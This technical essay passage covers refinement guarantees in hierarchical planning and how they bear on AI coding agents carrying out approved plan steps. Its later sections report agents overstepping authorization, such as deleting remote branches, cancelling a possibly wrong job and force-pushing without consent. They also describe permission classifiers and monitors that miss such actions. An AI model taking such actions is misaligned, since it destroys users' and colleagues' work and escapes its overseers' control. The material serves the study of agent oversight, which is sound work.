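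A step can also have both methods and a description of its preconditions and effects, in which case someone has to check that the two match. Bercher, Höller and colleagues compare several rules for this in *More than a Name?*. Under one of them, if a method's actions can run from a state that satisfies the task's precondition, they must bring about the task's stated effects. The four-deletion method $m_2$ passes if the stated effects are only that the local copies of A and B are gone. This rule ignores additional effects, as Bercher and colleagues point out, so it would not protect the remote copies.

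### The cost of writing methods

Letting an executor improvise helps when no method covers the situation. A standard HTN planner needs a method for every task in every situation it may meet, and returns no plan if one is missing. The two methods above don't cover a repository where the team has merged A but not B, so the planner would stop, while a competent executor would delete the local copy of A and leave B alone. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe writing complete methods as a long-standing bottleneck in AI.

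Written methods can also be wrong. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, recount how the organizers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, because its badly written domain knowledge had led it to produce plans that did not solve the competition's problems. The methods still defined a precise set of action sequences, but it was the wrong set. A refinement guarantee based on methods therefore depends on the methods being correct.

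A language model could write the methods before the agent starts work. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025), which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, warns that a generated planning model can be valid and coherent but describe a different task from the intended one, with errors that neither the parser nor the planner detects. Even a correct plan doesn't prove that the planning model is right, since a model of a different task may yield the same plan. A library that contains only $m_1$ and one that also contains a method for deleting C could return the same plan on the first day and behave differently on the second. Still, a person could read the second library and remove the extra method before any agent used it, which isn't possible if the executor decides how to carry out the step only when it gets there.

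### Letting a model fill the gaps

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built ChatHTN to get some of the flexibility of improvised decompositions without giving up the planner's guarantee. The program keeps a list of remaining tasks, a simulated state and the plan so far, and repeatedly takes the first task from the list.

1. If the task is an action, ChatHTN checks its precondition in the simulated state. If the precondition holds, it updates the state and adds the action to the plan. Otherwise, it abandons this line of search.
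2. If the task is compound and a written method applies, ChatHTN replaces the task with the method's subtasks, followed by a verifier task for its stated effects. If this leads nowhere, it tries the next method.
3. If no method leads to a plan, ChatHTN asks ChatGPT for a decomposition into actions. It puts these on the list, again followed by a verifier, and continues as before.

The request to ChatGPT contains the definitions of all the actions, the task with its preconditions and effects, the current state, and an instruction not to invent new actions. A second prompt asks ChatGPT to convert its answer into a bare list of action names and arguments that the planner can read.

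ChatHTN returns a plan only when its list is empty, and by then every verifier has run. Each compound task's effects therefore held when that task ended. A later task may undo them, so they are not all guaranteed to hold at the end of the plan.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on one typical problem in each of three domains: package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue with a drone. With the full set of methods, it solved all three problems without calling ChatGPT. They then removed either one method or all the methods for one task, and ChatHTN still found a plan every time within its five attempts, although one delivery test needed all five. Some of these tests needed no calls to ChatGPT because the missing method covered a special case that never came up. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed sequences of actions, and ChatHTN rejected them.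 With one problem per domain, these tests illustrate the guarantee well but give little evidence of how often ChatHTN would succeed elsewhere.

*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN so that it learns reusable methods from ChatGPT's suggestions. Suppose a drone has to rescue two survivors, Maria and John, from the same place, and no method covers a rescue. ChatGPT suggests flying there, picking Maria up, flying back and dropping her at the safe haven. Once the verifier confirms that Maria is safe, the program replaces the particular names in this sequence with variables to make a method, which it then uses for John without calling ChatGPT again.

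The new method also needs a precondition, which the program finds by working backward from the task's effects. This procedure is known as goal regression. Let $o_1, \dots, o_n$ be the actions and $g_n$ the effects that must hold at the end. For each action in turn, starting with the last, the program removes the facts that the action adds and includes the facts that it requires:

$$g_{i-1} = (g_i \setminus \mathrm{add}(o_i)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(o_i)$$

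The set $g_0$ is the method's precondition. In the rescue, it requires roughly that the survivor be at the given place and the drone at the safe haven.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila state that a learned method achieves its task's effects wherever its precondition holds. This seems to need one more assumption, because the formula leaves out what the actions delete. If two variables that stood for different objects in the original sequence later stand for the same one, an action could delete a fact that a later action needs. The guarantee for finished plans doesn't depend on this assumption, because ChatHTN also runs a verifier after every learned method.

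Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed one method at a time and ran ten random problems three times each, with and without learning. The delivery problems had five packages to move among three cities and plans of roughly 50 to 80 actions. The rescue problems had five survivors and plans of about 20 to 50 actions. Learning consistently reduced calls to ChatGPT, and the program solved at least as many problems as it did without learning, sometimes more. Xu and Muñoz-Avila attribute the extra successes to fewer chances for error. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time, for example, five separate rescues would all succeed only 59% of the time, while a program that needed only one correct answer and reused it would succeed 90% of the time.

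Success was low when the method for the top-level task was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the entire sequence of actions at once. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old in 2025, and a current model would probably do better. The learning procedure is also limited because it can store only fixed sequences of actions. It learns a method for exactly two survivors from a rescue of two survivors in one place. In the repository, it could learn how to delete two merged branches but would need a new method for three.

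In an agent that cleans up branches, a program that learns methods could store a suggestion that also deletes the remote copies, because verifiers check only the listed effects. It could then repeat the extra deletions in other repositories. But the stored method would be a written rule, so a person could read it, see the remote deletions and remove the rule. The planner could then no longer get those deletions from that rule.

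Both programs rely on a good deal of formal material that people wrote beforehand. Every action has preconditions and effects, the planner knows the complete starting state, and the user's request is already a list of formal tasks. Each compound task also needs stated preconditions and effects. Xu and Muñoz-Avila explain that this is because methods normally give a compound task its meaning, so when the methods are missing, something else has to specify what ChatGPT should achieve.

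In the household domain, for instance, one effect is that the house is clean, which a written rule defines as every room being clean. To use ChatHTN on the repository, someone would have to write a similar rule defining when its branches are clean.

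## Checking that concrete actions refine an abstract plan

Method $m_1$ for cleaning up branches deletes only the local copies of A and B, while $m_2$ also deletes their remote copies. Suppose the team wants to delete the local copies and keep the remote ones. A planner that knows this goal will choose $m_1$, so it needs only one of the methods to work. A reviewer who approves $\textit{clean-up}$ and leaves the choice to an executor cannot be sure the remote copies will be kept unless both methods keep them.

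Refinement guarantees differ in the same way. Let $\mathrm{Ref}(P)$ be the set of executable refinements of an abstract plan $P$, and let $\varphi$ be a condition on the final state. A guarantee can take either of two forms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{some:}\quad & \exists r \in \mathrm{Ref}(P):\ \varphi \text{ holds after } r\\
\text{every:}\quad & \mathrm{Ref}(P) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and }\ \forall r \in \mathrm{Ref}(P):\ \varphi \text{ holds after } r
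\end{aligned}$$

The "every" form requires at least one executable refinement because otherwise a plan with no executable refinement would satisfy it for any $\varphi$. Planning theorists often aim for the "some" form. For example, a hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if every plan that solves a problem at the abstract level has at least one refinement that solves it at the concrete level.

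When a task gains a new method, the refinements that worked before still work, so a guarantee that some refinement works still holds. A guarantee that every refinement works may no longer hold, because the new method can introduce refinements that fail. Giving an executor more freedom therefore makes the "some" guarantee easier to prove and the "every" guarantee harder.

### Legality criteria for methods

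Bercher and colleagues use the name *legality criteria* for the rules that test whether a compound task's methods match its stated effects. Their example is a robot that moves an object $o$ from $x$ to $y$ by picking it up and placing it:

| Task | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| $\textit{move}(o,x,y)$ | $o$ is at $x$ | $o$ is at $y$ and no longer at $x$ |
| $\textit{pick}(o,x)$ | $o$ is at $x$; the hand is open | The robot holds $o$; the hand is not open; $o$ is no longer at $x$ |
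| $\textit{place}(o,y)$ | The robot holds $o$ | $o$ is at $y$; the hand is open; the robot no longer holds $o$ |

The method for $\textit{move}$ also contains a causal link, which records that $\textit{place}$ relies on $\textit{pick}$ to get the robot holding the object. The link rules out any step between the two that would make the robot let go of the object.

The weakest criterion is *downward compatibility*. Each precondition of the compound task must also be a precondition of some step in the method, and no causal link in the method may already supply it to that step. Each effect of the task must also be an effect of some step. The method for $\textit{move}$ meets both conditions because $\textit{pick}$ requires the object to be at $x$ and removes it from there, and $\textit{place}$ puts it at $y$.

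A method can be downward compatible even if a later step undoes one of the stated effects. Suppose the stated effects of $\textit{clean-up}$ are that the local copies of A and B are gone. A method that deletes both copies and then restores A from a backup is still downward compatible, because each stated effect occurs at some point.

Biundo and Schattenberg's stricter criterion is the one from the previous section, which concerns the state at the end. In the version that Bercher and colleagues give, the method must be downward compatible, and every step that can come first must have all of the compound task's preconditions among its own. Let $t$ be the method's sequence of steps, $c$ the compound task, and $\gamma(s,t)$ the state that results from running $t$ in $s$. The main requirement is then

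$$\forall s:\ \big(s \models \mathrm{pre}(c) \ \text{ and } \ t \text{ is executable in } s\big) \ \Rightarrow\ \gamma(s,t) \models \mathrm{eff}(c).$$

At least one state must satisfy the condition on the left. If the method leaves the order of its steps open, every permitted order must be executable and achieve the effects. The method that restores A now fails. The method for $\textit{move}$ passes because the criterion applies only to states in which the method can run. It cannot run when the robot's hand is full, even though $\textit{move}$ has no precondition about the hand.

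If all of a task's methods pass and contain only concrete actions, the task has an "every" guarantee for its stated effects. Those effects hold at the end whichever method the executor chooses, as long as that method can run and no other task interferes.

The guarantee can fail if a method contains another compound task. Suppose a method for $\textit{clean-up}$ deletes the local copies of A and B and then calls a compound task $\textit{archive}(A)$, whose only stated effect is that an archive of A exists. The method for $\textit{archive}(A)$ fetches a new local copy from the server and packs it. Each method meets the criterion on its own, but a local copy of A exists at the end. As Bercher and colleagues explain, the criterion covers only a compound subtask's stated effects, and the subtask's methods may have others.

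Some of the other criteria in the survey are stricter about preconditions. Russell and Norvig require a compound task to list every precondition that its methods do not supply. The task $\textit{clean-up}$ would then have to require remote copies of A and B, because $m_2$ needs them, and nobody could use it in a repository that had only local copies, even though $m_1$ would work there. Yang's criterion is more lenient in one respect. A method need not be executable from any single state, because other tasks in the plan may supply what it lacks partway through. That suits a planner that is still assembling a plan, but it is less useful to a reviewer, because a method can pass without being executable as written.

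### Angelic semantics

Accounting for nested tasks requires considering every concrete sequence that a step can eventually become. Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe did this in 2007 with *angelic semantics*, which describes a high-level action by the set of states that an agent can reach by carrying it out. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a Ph.D., which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. A student could never plan them all, so it helps to know whether a high-level plan works before considering how to carry it out.

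For a high-level action $h$ and a set of starting states $S$, let $R(S,h)$ be the set of states that some refinement of $h$ can reach from a state in $S$. For a plan of several actions, the states that one action can reach become the starting states of the next:

$$R(S, \langle h_1, h_2 \rangle) = R(R(S,h_1),\, h_2)$$

A plan $P$ works if it can reach at least one state in the goal set $G$, that is, if $R(\{s_0\},P) \cap G \neq \varnothing$. This guarantees that some refinement of $P$ reaches the goal. The guarantee is called "angelic" because it assumes the agent will make the remaining choices in its own interest.

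Exact reachable sets are often too expensive to compute, so a planner can use a lower bound $R^-$, which contains only reachable states, and an upper bound $R^+$, which contains all of them and perhaps others:

$$R^- \subseteq R \subseteq R^+$$

If the upper bound contains no goal state, no refinement reaches the goal and the planner discards the plan. If the lower bound contains a goal state, some refinement reaches the goal, and the planner can commit to the plan. Otherwise, the planner replaces one high-level action with its possible refinements and tests the resulting plans. After committing, the planner selects a goal state in the lower bound and works backward to find a starting state for each action. Each action then becomes a smaller planning problem with a known start and end.

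The same bounds can answer a reviewer's question if one tests whether they lie inside $G$:

| What the bounds show | What follows |
|---|---|
| $R^- \cap G \neq \varnothing$ | Some refinement ends in $G$ |
| $R^+ \cap G = \varnothing$ | No refinement ends in $G$ |
| $R^+ \subseteq G$ | Every executable refinement ends in $G$ |
| $R^- \not\subseteq G$ | At least one refinement ends outside $G$ |

For $\textit{clean-up}$, the exact reachable set from $s_0$ contains two states, one for each method:

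$$\begin{aligned}
s_1 &= \{\textit{local}(C), \textit{remote}(A), \textit{remote}(B), \textit{remote}(C), \textit{merged}(A), \textit{merged}(B)\}\\
s_2 &= \{\textit{local}(C), \textit{remote}(C), \textit{merged}(A), \textit{merged}(B)\}
\end{aligned}$$

Let $G$ contain the states where the local copies of A and B are gone and all three remote copies remain. Then $s_1$ is in $G$ and $s_2$ is not. The plan works under the angelic definition, so a planner would be right to commit to it and use $m_1$, but a reviewer who cares about the remote copies should reject the plan or ask for a narrower step. If $G$ required only that the local copies of A and B be gone, both states would be in $G$ and the reviewer could leave the choice to the executor.

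Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, apply angelic semantics to the cost of a plan. In one of their problems, a robot must reach a goal through doors that open only when it presses the right switches. An abstract action might be "stay in region 2 until you enter region 3", which stands for every path that does so. They put lower and upper bounds on the cost of each abstract action and discard an abstract plan when its lower bound exceeds another plan's upper bound. This never discards the optimal plan if the bounds are correct and every concrete path in an abstract action is included in at least one of its refinements. With abstractions of this kind, they found near-optimal plans in problems with $10^{13}$ states.

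Their upper bound is also a "some" guarantee, meaning that from every starting state in a given set, at least one path has a cost no higher than the bound. An executor that took an arbitrary path through region 2 could move around there for any length of time before entering region 3, and its path would still count as a refinement.

### Refinement mappings and sound abstraction

A third approach gives the abstract plan its own theory and proves that this theory fits the concrete one. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes the same agent at a high level and at a low level. Both descriptions use the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions, and each has its own facts and actions. A *refinement mapping* $m$ translates each high-level fact into a condition on low-level facts, and each high-level action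 into a program of low-level actions. The program may leave some choices open.

In their running example, an agent has to take a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The mapping includes these translations:

$$\begin{aligned}
m(\textit{deliver}(x)) &= \textit{unload}(x);\ \textit{getSignature}(x)\\
m(\textit{Delivered}(x)) &= \textit{Unloaded}(x) \wedge \textit{Signed}(x)\\
m(\textit{Priority}(x)) &= \textit{BadWeather} \vee \textit{Express}(x)
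\end{aligned}$$

The high-level action of taking a route becomes a program that takes one road to a fixed intermediate stop and another from there, without specifying which roads.

The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* of the low-level one if one can pair their situations, beginning with the two initial situations, so that three conditions hold for every pair:

1. The two situations agree on all high-level facts, as translated by $m$.
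2. If a high-level action is possible, its program can run to completion at the low level, and the resulting situations form another pair.
3. If the program for a high-level action can run to completion, the action is possible at the high level, and the resulting situations form another pair, whichever way the program ran.

Such a pairing is called a bisimulation. If the low-level theory leaves some facts unspecified, a pairing must exist for every way of specifying them.

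Suppose the high-level theory implies that the agent can carry out a plan $\vec\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ will then hold. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that some refinement of $\vec\alpha$ is then executable and achieves $m(\varphi)$. They also prove a result of the "every" form. Let $\mathrm{Do}(m(\vec\alpha), S_0, s)$ mean that the programs for $\vec\alpha$ can run to completion from the initial situation $S_0$ and end in $s$. Then

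$$\big(\exists s.\ \mathrm{Do}(m(\vec\alpha), S_0, s) \wedge m(\varphi)[s]\big) \ \supset\ \big(\forall s.\ \mathrm{Do}(m(\vec\alpha), S_0, s) \supset m(\varphi)[s]\big).$$

If one completed refinement of $\vec\alpha$ achieves $\varphi$, they all do. High-level actions are deterministic, so $\vec\alpha$ leads to a single high-level situation. By condition 3, every completed refinement ends in a low-level situation paired with it. By condition 1, paired situations agree on the high-level facts, so all these low-level situations agree with one another on those facts.

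Because of the pairing, an agent can also refine each action separately. Suppose the high-level plan is $\alpha$ followed by $\beta$. However the agent carries out $\alpha$, it ends in a situation paired with the high-level situation in which $\beta$ is possible. By condition 2, the program for $\beta$ can then run, so the agent never has to go back and carry out $\alpha$ in another way. If a plan has five actions with ten refinements each, a search that treats the actions separately considers at most 50 refinements, whereas the complete plan has 100,000 combinations.

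Angelic semantics doesn't offer this independence. Suppose the agent plans to clean up the branches and then publish A from its remote copy. The plan works under the angelic definition because the agent can choose $m_1$. But an executor that has already chosen $m_2$ cannot publish anything. A sound abstraction cannot contain both actions as they stand, because publishing would be possible after one refinement of $\textit{clean-up}$ and impossible after the other.

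### A sound abstraction of the branch step

To build a sound abstraction for the branch example, let a high-level action $\textit{clean-up}$ stand for a program that runs either $m_1$ or $m_2$, and use two high-level facts:

$$\begin{aligned}
m(\textit{ready}) &= \textit{local}(A) \wedge \textit{local}(B)\\
m(\textit{tidy}) &= \neg\textit{local}(A) \wedge \neg\textit{local}(B)
\end{aligned}$$

The action requires $\textit{ready}$, makes it false and makes $\textit{tidy}$ true. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that checking soundness requires establishing three conditions from the low-level theory. The initial high-level facts must be true in translation. After any sequence of completed high-level actions, each action's translated precondition must hold exactly when its program can run, and its translated effects must be correct for every way of running the program. All three conditions hold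 here, so every completed refinement leaves the repository tidy in the defined sense.

We can add a third fact, $\textit{backed-up}$, which is true when the server has copies of both A and B. It is true after $m_1$ and false after $m_2$, so no deterministic description of $\textit{clean-up}$ can be correct about it for both methods, and the proof of soundness fails. The reviewer learns from this failure that $\textit{backed-up}$ depends on the executor's choice.

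Banihashemi and colleagues suggest two ways to repair an abstraction like this. The designer can use more abstract facts, which here means dropping $\textit{backed-up}$. This restores the guarantee because the abstract language can no longer express the reviewer's question. The designer can also split the action into $\textit{clean-up-local}$, which stands for $m_1$, and $\textit{clean-up-everywhere}$, which stands for $m_2$, so that the reviewer can decide about the remote copies before the agent starts.

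A refinement mapping can also help an observer describe what an agent has done. This works only if no complete refinement of one high-level action is also a complete refinement of another, or the beginning of one. The two new actions violate this condition. After the agent deletes the local copies of A and B, it may have completed $\textit{clean-up-local}$ or be halfway through $\textit{clean-up-everywhere}$. If $m_2$ deleted the remote copies first, an observer could tell from the first deletion which action the agent was carrying out.

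### Choices that the agent does not control

So far, only the agent has had choices to make. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) adds choices made by the environment. The agent's choices are angelic, while the environment's are *devilish*, meaning the agent must be prepared for any of them. A *weak plan* succeeds if the environment reacts favorably, while a *strong plan* is a strategy that succeeds however the environment reacts.

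Their example is a driver whose tire may go flat on any road and who can fix it only where there is a spare. The short route to the destination is a weak plan because its one intermediate location has no spare, so a flat tire there would strand the driver. A longer route stops only at places with spares, so it can form part of a strong plan. The main theorem is that an abstract strong plan has a concrete refinement that is also a strong plan, provided the agent can always execute the abstract plan's actions to completion at the concrete level.

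The theorem combines the two kinds of guarantee. It covers every reaction of the environment, but shows only that some refinement works, because the agent can choose a good one. A reviewer who leaves the details to an executor controls neither the environment nor the executor's choices. The reviewer must therefore treat those choices as demonic too, meaning that an approved plan guarantees only what holds even if the executor chooses badly.

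### What the guarantees leave out

Every guarantee here depends on a model. Vega-Brown and Roy criticize earlier robot planners for guarantees that hold only if the supplied abstraction is taken for granted. The conditions they propose ensure that an abstraction preserves the best plan, but the concrete problem is still a model of the robot's surroundings. In the delivery example, the agent can always get a signature after unloading the shipment, so the proof does not cover a café where nobody is there to sign.

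The guarantees also cover only what the abstract vocabulary can express. If that vocabulary contains only $\textit{ready}$ and $\textit{tidy}$, a program that also deleted both copies of C would still be an acceptable refinement of $\textit{clean-up}$. A sound abstraction compares the two levels only before and after each high-level action, so a program could delete C temporarily during an action without affecting the proof. To rule out temporary deletion, the designer would have to split the action further or add a condition on the intermediate states.

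The "every" result for sound abstractions applies only to completed refinements, so an executor can still make a poor choice and get stuck partway through a program. Banihashemi and colleagues note that, with incomplete information, the refinement that works can also differ from one possible world to another. For example, if the low-level theory does not specify which of two roads is closed, it may imply that one of them leads to the café without implying which. With complete information, a planner can always find a specific sequence of actions.

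Someone also has to write the abstraction. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) automates part of this with a method for computing the high-level initial facts, preconditions and effects from a low-level theory and a suitably restricted refinement mapping. A plan step like "Clean up old branches" comes with no mapping, so a program can't compute an abstraction for it until someone decides which actions may carry it out and what "clean" means.

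### Abstractions written by a language model

A language model might supply the abstraction if it is told what the abstraction is for. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested this by giving GPT-4o a concrete planning domain and problem in PDDL, a short description of the domain, and the purpose of the abstraction in plain English. The model had to write an abstract domain and problem that met this purpose.

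The researchers wrote 35 new benchmarks of four kinds and ran each five times:

- *Alternative actions.* Booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb both become booking accommodation.
- *Sequences of actions.* Entering a username and then a password becomes logging in.
- *Parameters.* A hotel-booking domain no longer distinguishes rooms by their view.
- *Alternative sequences.* Holding a workshop in a lecture hall and holding it online, each of which takes two actions, become one way of delivering a workshop.

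The program VAL checked the syntax of GPT-4o's output, and the planner Fast Downward tried to find a plan. Human experts then compared each result with a sound abstraction that a knowledge engineer had written, but could accept other reasonable solutions. They scored separately how many of the necessary changes GPT-4o made correctly and whether it left unchanged what should stay the same.

The table shows the first of these scores. The averages weight every benchmark equally. "One example" means that the prompt included a complete worked example from another domain.

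| What GPT-4o had to abstract | Prompt | Benchmarks | Average score | Range across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No complete example | 10 | 99.7% | 96.9–100% |
| Alternative actions | No complete example | 8 | 91.0% | 75.1–100% |
| Alternative actions | One example | 8 | 97.3% | 87.1–100% |
| Sequences of actions | One example | 11 | 80.1% | 48.0–100% |
| Alternative sequences | One example | 6 | 60.8% | 43.9–69.6% |

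GPT-4o was better at abstracting actions than facts. When it had to combine sequences, it usually merged the actions correctly, and the planner found the right high-level plan in most cases. But it often failed to replace several low-level facts with one high-level fact. In the hardest category, it also used the keyword "or" in preconditions, although the prompt prohibited this. Fast Downward often missed such errors. On a benchmark about planning events, it found only three syntax errors over the five runs, while VAL found 14.

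Other mistakes came from combining too much. One software-development benchmark had two actions for fixing bugs and one for creating a wireframe, a sketch of a screen's layout. GPT-4o was supposed to combine only the bug fixes, but it sometimes turned the wireframe into a general "task" as well. In a delivery domain, it sometimes merged collecting an order and handing it to the customer into a single action when the experts expected two. The researchers say that a more specific description and purpose can fix this. GPT-4o's explanations of its choices also sometimes did not match the domain it had generated, so a reviewer who read only the explanation could approve an abstraction different from the one described.

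GPT-4o was already an old model when the study was done, and current models would probably score higher. A higher score would still not guarantee refinement, because the researchers did not ask for a refinement mapping or formally verify that any abstraction was sound. They outline a method in which the purpose is expressed as formal constraints on the mapping. A model checker could then test soundness, since each problem has finitely many objects and a complete initial state. Someone would still have to find a suitable mapping and translate the English purpose into constraints.

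In one of the cooking benchmarks, the concrete actions are washing, chopping, marinating and grilling, and the abstract actions are "prepare" and "cook". The researchers accept abstractions that put marinating in either "prepare" or "cook", so without a mapping, someone who approves "prepare" can't know whether the food will be marinated when that step is finished.

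## When the wording of a step is the only test

Someone who approves the step "Clean up old branches" without any methods, effect description or mapping can still judge whether the agent's actions fit the words. A sequence of concrete actions *fits the wording* of a step if a competent reader who knows the situation would accept it as a way of carrying out the step. A refinement relation is a much firmer basis for this kind of judgment because someone defined its test in advance.

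The line between actions that fit a step's wording and actions that don't is vague. Rereading "clean up old branches" won't settle whether the step covers remote copies. Researchers who measure how far agents overreach have to allow for this vagueness. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call an agent overeager if it goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect, and the models that judge their transcripts can mark a verdict as a "tough call". When Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded from 0 to 10 how explicitly the user had asked for an action. Refinement doesn't come in degrees, because the methods either can produce a sequence or they can't.

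Fit also depends on context. The step naturally covers remote copies in a team that deletes a branch's remote copy as soon as it merges the branch, but not in a team that uses the server as an archive. A refinement relation can depend on circumstances too, as with the earlier effect description, in which only merged branches are deleted. But it specifies which facts matter, so a program can look them up. An executor that has only the English sentence must also work out which facts about the team are relevant.

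People often judge whether an action fits a step only after the agent has acted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark in which language models judge completed runs, found that human reviewers agreed with 97% of the models' authorization verdicts in a sample, but it warns that a model may count an action as in scope when a person would read the scope more narrowly. A program can also check a refinement relation after the agent acts, but the correct answer does not depend on who checks it or how much damage the agent did.

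### Three requests

Anthropic published three useful cases in March 2026. It adapted two from its internal incident log and took the third from an analysis of a classifier's mistakes.

In the branch case, the agent tried to delete remote branches that matched a pattern. An effect description would have settled whether this was allowed. The earlier one protects every remote copy, so it rules the deletion out. A description that included remote copies in the deletion might have allowed it, but someone would still have had to check that the pattern selected the right branches, because a branch's name may not show whether the team has merged it.

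In the second case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant another job and that the one the agent chose could have belonged to someone else. As a formal action for user $u$ and job $j$, the request might look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\textit{cancel}(u,j)\\
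&\quad \mathrm{pre} = \{\textit{running}(j), \textit{owns}(u,j)\}\\
&\quad \mathrm{add} = \varnothing\\
&\quad \mathrm{del} = \{\textit{running}(j)\}
\end{aligned}$$

The precondition rules out a colleague's job. But if the user has two jobs running, either one satisfies it, so the plan still needs a value for $j$. A formal plan that names job 12 does not permit the agent to cancel job 21, however similar their names. The English phrase "my job" can be just as precise if the user has only one job.

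The third request was "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a branch into the main version of a project. The classifier treated "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. A force-push overwrites the branch's history on the server and can discard other people's work.

An agent could clean up a pull request by adding a commit with corrections, or by rewriting the earlier commits and force-pushing. Both could leave the same files, so both would satisfy an effect description that covered only the files. With a fixed set of decomposition methods, the force-push would be a refinement only if the set included it. Users of Claude Code can get part of this protection from a rule that requires their approval for particular commands, such as pushes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program applies such rules before the classifier,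 so nobody has to decide what "clean up" covers.

All three requests were user instructions, not steps in an approved plan, but the executor receives an approved step in the same form, as English text in its context. Approval shows that the user accepted the sentence, but it doesn't add a delete list, a value for $j$ or a set of methods.

An approved step may be easier to interpret than a bare request, because the agent has usually inspected the project before writing it and the neighboring steps provide context. It can also be harder, because asking what the author meant, as a reader would with an instruction, may not settle the meaning. The model chose the words, and the user who agreed to them may have understood them differently. For example, an agent that has just listed the remote branches might write "clean up old branches" with those in its context, while the user who approves the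 step is thinking of the branches on their laptop.

### The objection from shared norms

These cases may make English seem less precise than it is, because people don't interpret requests by literal meaning alone. Few colleagues would excuse a new employee who deleted someone's unfinished work and then pointed out that the request had said "branches". On this view, norms shared by everyone in the profession supply most of the information that an effect description would.

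In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches. They varied how clearly the request stated the action and identified its target, but kept the environment and the correct answer fixed. They counted a run as a safe success if the agent did what was intended and nothing more. Among runs in which the agent acted, the safe success rate fell from 50.9% with the clearest statement of the action to 29.4% with the vaguest. It fell from 67.9% to 8.6% when the target became vague. The researchers conclude that agents can recover from weak wording if there is only one possible target.

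The models in this benchmark were small or old, so the absolute rates are probably too pessimistic for current agents. The drop to 8.6% is also partly due to the scoring, because the vaguest targets, phrases such as "the old one", matched several objects and the scoring program accepted only one. An agent that chose another was marked wrong even though its choice may have fitted the words equally well, and better knowledge of English would not have helped it.

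Anthropic's classifier tests the limits of norms more directly, because it judges whether the user authorized an action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By this standard, "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch delete, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order.

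The user's words help. A version Anthropic tried that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

Anthropic tested the full system on 52 real overeager actions, collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Its quick first stage, which answers without reasoning, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The sample is small, so nine misses out of 52 would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

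In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted something that looked like permission, such as "clean up the PR" or an earlier approval of a similar action, without establishing that it covered the action in question. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Later results show that the classifier is useful, but not that this problem has gone away. In a study that Anthropic reported in August 2026, the classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands as permission prompts stopped 13.6%. But the study tested whether the classifier recognized obvious danger, and in most of the earlier misses it had already recognized the danger. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested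 occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

Auto mode performs much worse when a request leaves the target open. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests about branches, computing jobs, services and stored files, and listed which objects the agent could change and which it had to preserve. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorized actions. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Anthropic also warns in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

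### Adding what the request left out

A classifier might fail on such requests because it misreads them or because they lack the information it needs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, distinguished between these explanations. They ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each of which has a model that approves or blocks actions. The three models approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions, with no significant evidence that they blocked these more often than authorized ones.

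Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any tool. The researchers then added one sentence with the missing rule to each request. For a request to clean up stored files, for example, the sentence limited deletions to files in the development area that belonged to the user Alex and to a component called auth. This defines a set of permitted targets:

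$$T = \{x : \textit{area}(x) = \textit{dev},\ \textit{owner}(x) = \textit{alex},\ \textit{component}(x) = \textit{auth}\}$$

An action is in scope if everything it changes belongs to $T$. This is only part of a refinement relation, since an agent that deletes nothing also stays in scope. But it limits the possible effects, which the branch and job requests did not.

The table shows how the checkers judged the same recorded actions with and without the added sentence. The last column comes from complete runs of the tasks.

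| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Runs that ended in the correct state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | 25% → 94% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | 34% → 99% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | 21% → 49% |

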